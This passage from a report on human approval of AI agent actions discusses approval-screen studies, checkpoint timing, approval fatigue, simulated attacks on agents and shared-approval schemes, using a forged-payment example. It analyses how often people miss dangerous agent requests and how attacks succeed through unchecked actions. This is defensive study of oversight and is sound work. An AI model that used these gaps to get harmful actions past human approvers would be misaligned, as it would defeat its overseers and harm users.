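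The study of the Cumulative Consent Ledger suggests that a better screen helps users judge requests. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Harmless requests approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
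| Arguments, original instruction and full log | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the full log | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger did better than the log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The ledger made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen.

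Even with the shortest description, these volunteers refused 45 per cent of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's study. The two studies differed in their tasks and in the proportion of dangerous requests. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were dangerous, which gave them reason to read carefully, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. A bookkeeper who approves genuine invoices all year is closer to the position of Anthropic's testers.

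*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies how often an agent should stop during a long task for the user to check its work. If each step has a probability p of being right, the chance that all n steps are right is pⁿ. For the paper's shopping task, with eight steps and p = 0.875, that is about 34 per cent. The method chooses when to ask by weighing the time each check takes against the expected time needed to find mistakes and redo steps later.

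In a test with 48 people, checks along the way cut the average time per task by 13.5 per cent compared with a single check at the end, from 265 to 229 seconds. Thirty-nine of the 48 preferred them, which shows that people will accept interruptions that save them work. The saving was about 29 per cent when the agent made its mistake early, but late mistakes took 4.5 per cent longer to deal with. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, and none involved an attacker. The method counts only time, so it can't determine how often to ask about payments, where a single missed error could cost 4,200 euros.

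### Whether asking only moves the responsibility

If people catch about one dangerous command in seven, a developer who relies on their approval prevents little harm and can blame them when harm occurs. In Case 3, the developer could point to a signed record proving that the bookkeeper approved the exact account, but the bookkeeper could not tell from an account number whether it belonged to Birch.

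A common reply is that people answer better when questions are rare and specific, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic's testers missed more as prompts accumulated, and volunteers in the ledger study approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more detail. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. That comparison is weaker evidence, since people may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach.

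Asking less often would not be enough, because Anthropic's testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Better screens did not solve the problem either, since people using the ledger still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. None of these studies tested questions that were both rare and specific, with attacks as uncommon as they are in ordinary work.

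Kodathala and colleagues simulated the trade-off using an assumed rate at which people tire. Attacks succeeded in 35 per cent of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 31 per cent when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions that the system allowed without asking. Under these assumptions, asking fewer questions made each answer more reliable, but attacks through unchecked actions cancelled most of the benefit.

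Another way to ask users less often is to let them share approvals, as PerMIT does. Once enough people have accepted an item for a tool, others can use that item without checking it. Jiang and colleagues calculate that, on each attempt, a harmful item would have at most a 0.9 per cent chance of being approved this way, assuming that each honest reviewer catches at least 60 per cent of harmful items. If reviewers catch only 13.6 per cent, the rate Anthropic measured for dangerous commands, the same formula gives an upper limit above 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. Reviewers may also make the same mistake, for example if everyone in the accounts department receives the same forged email.

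The data therefore support using confirmation to establish what the user permits, but not to detect fraud. When the account does not match the supplier records, the harness can hold the payment and ask the bookkeeper whether anyone has phoned Birch on the number already on file. The bookkeeper can find that out, but with only another "approve" button they would have to guess whether the payment is legitimate.
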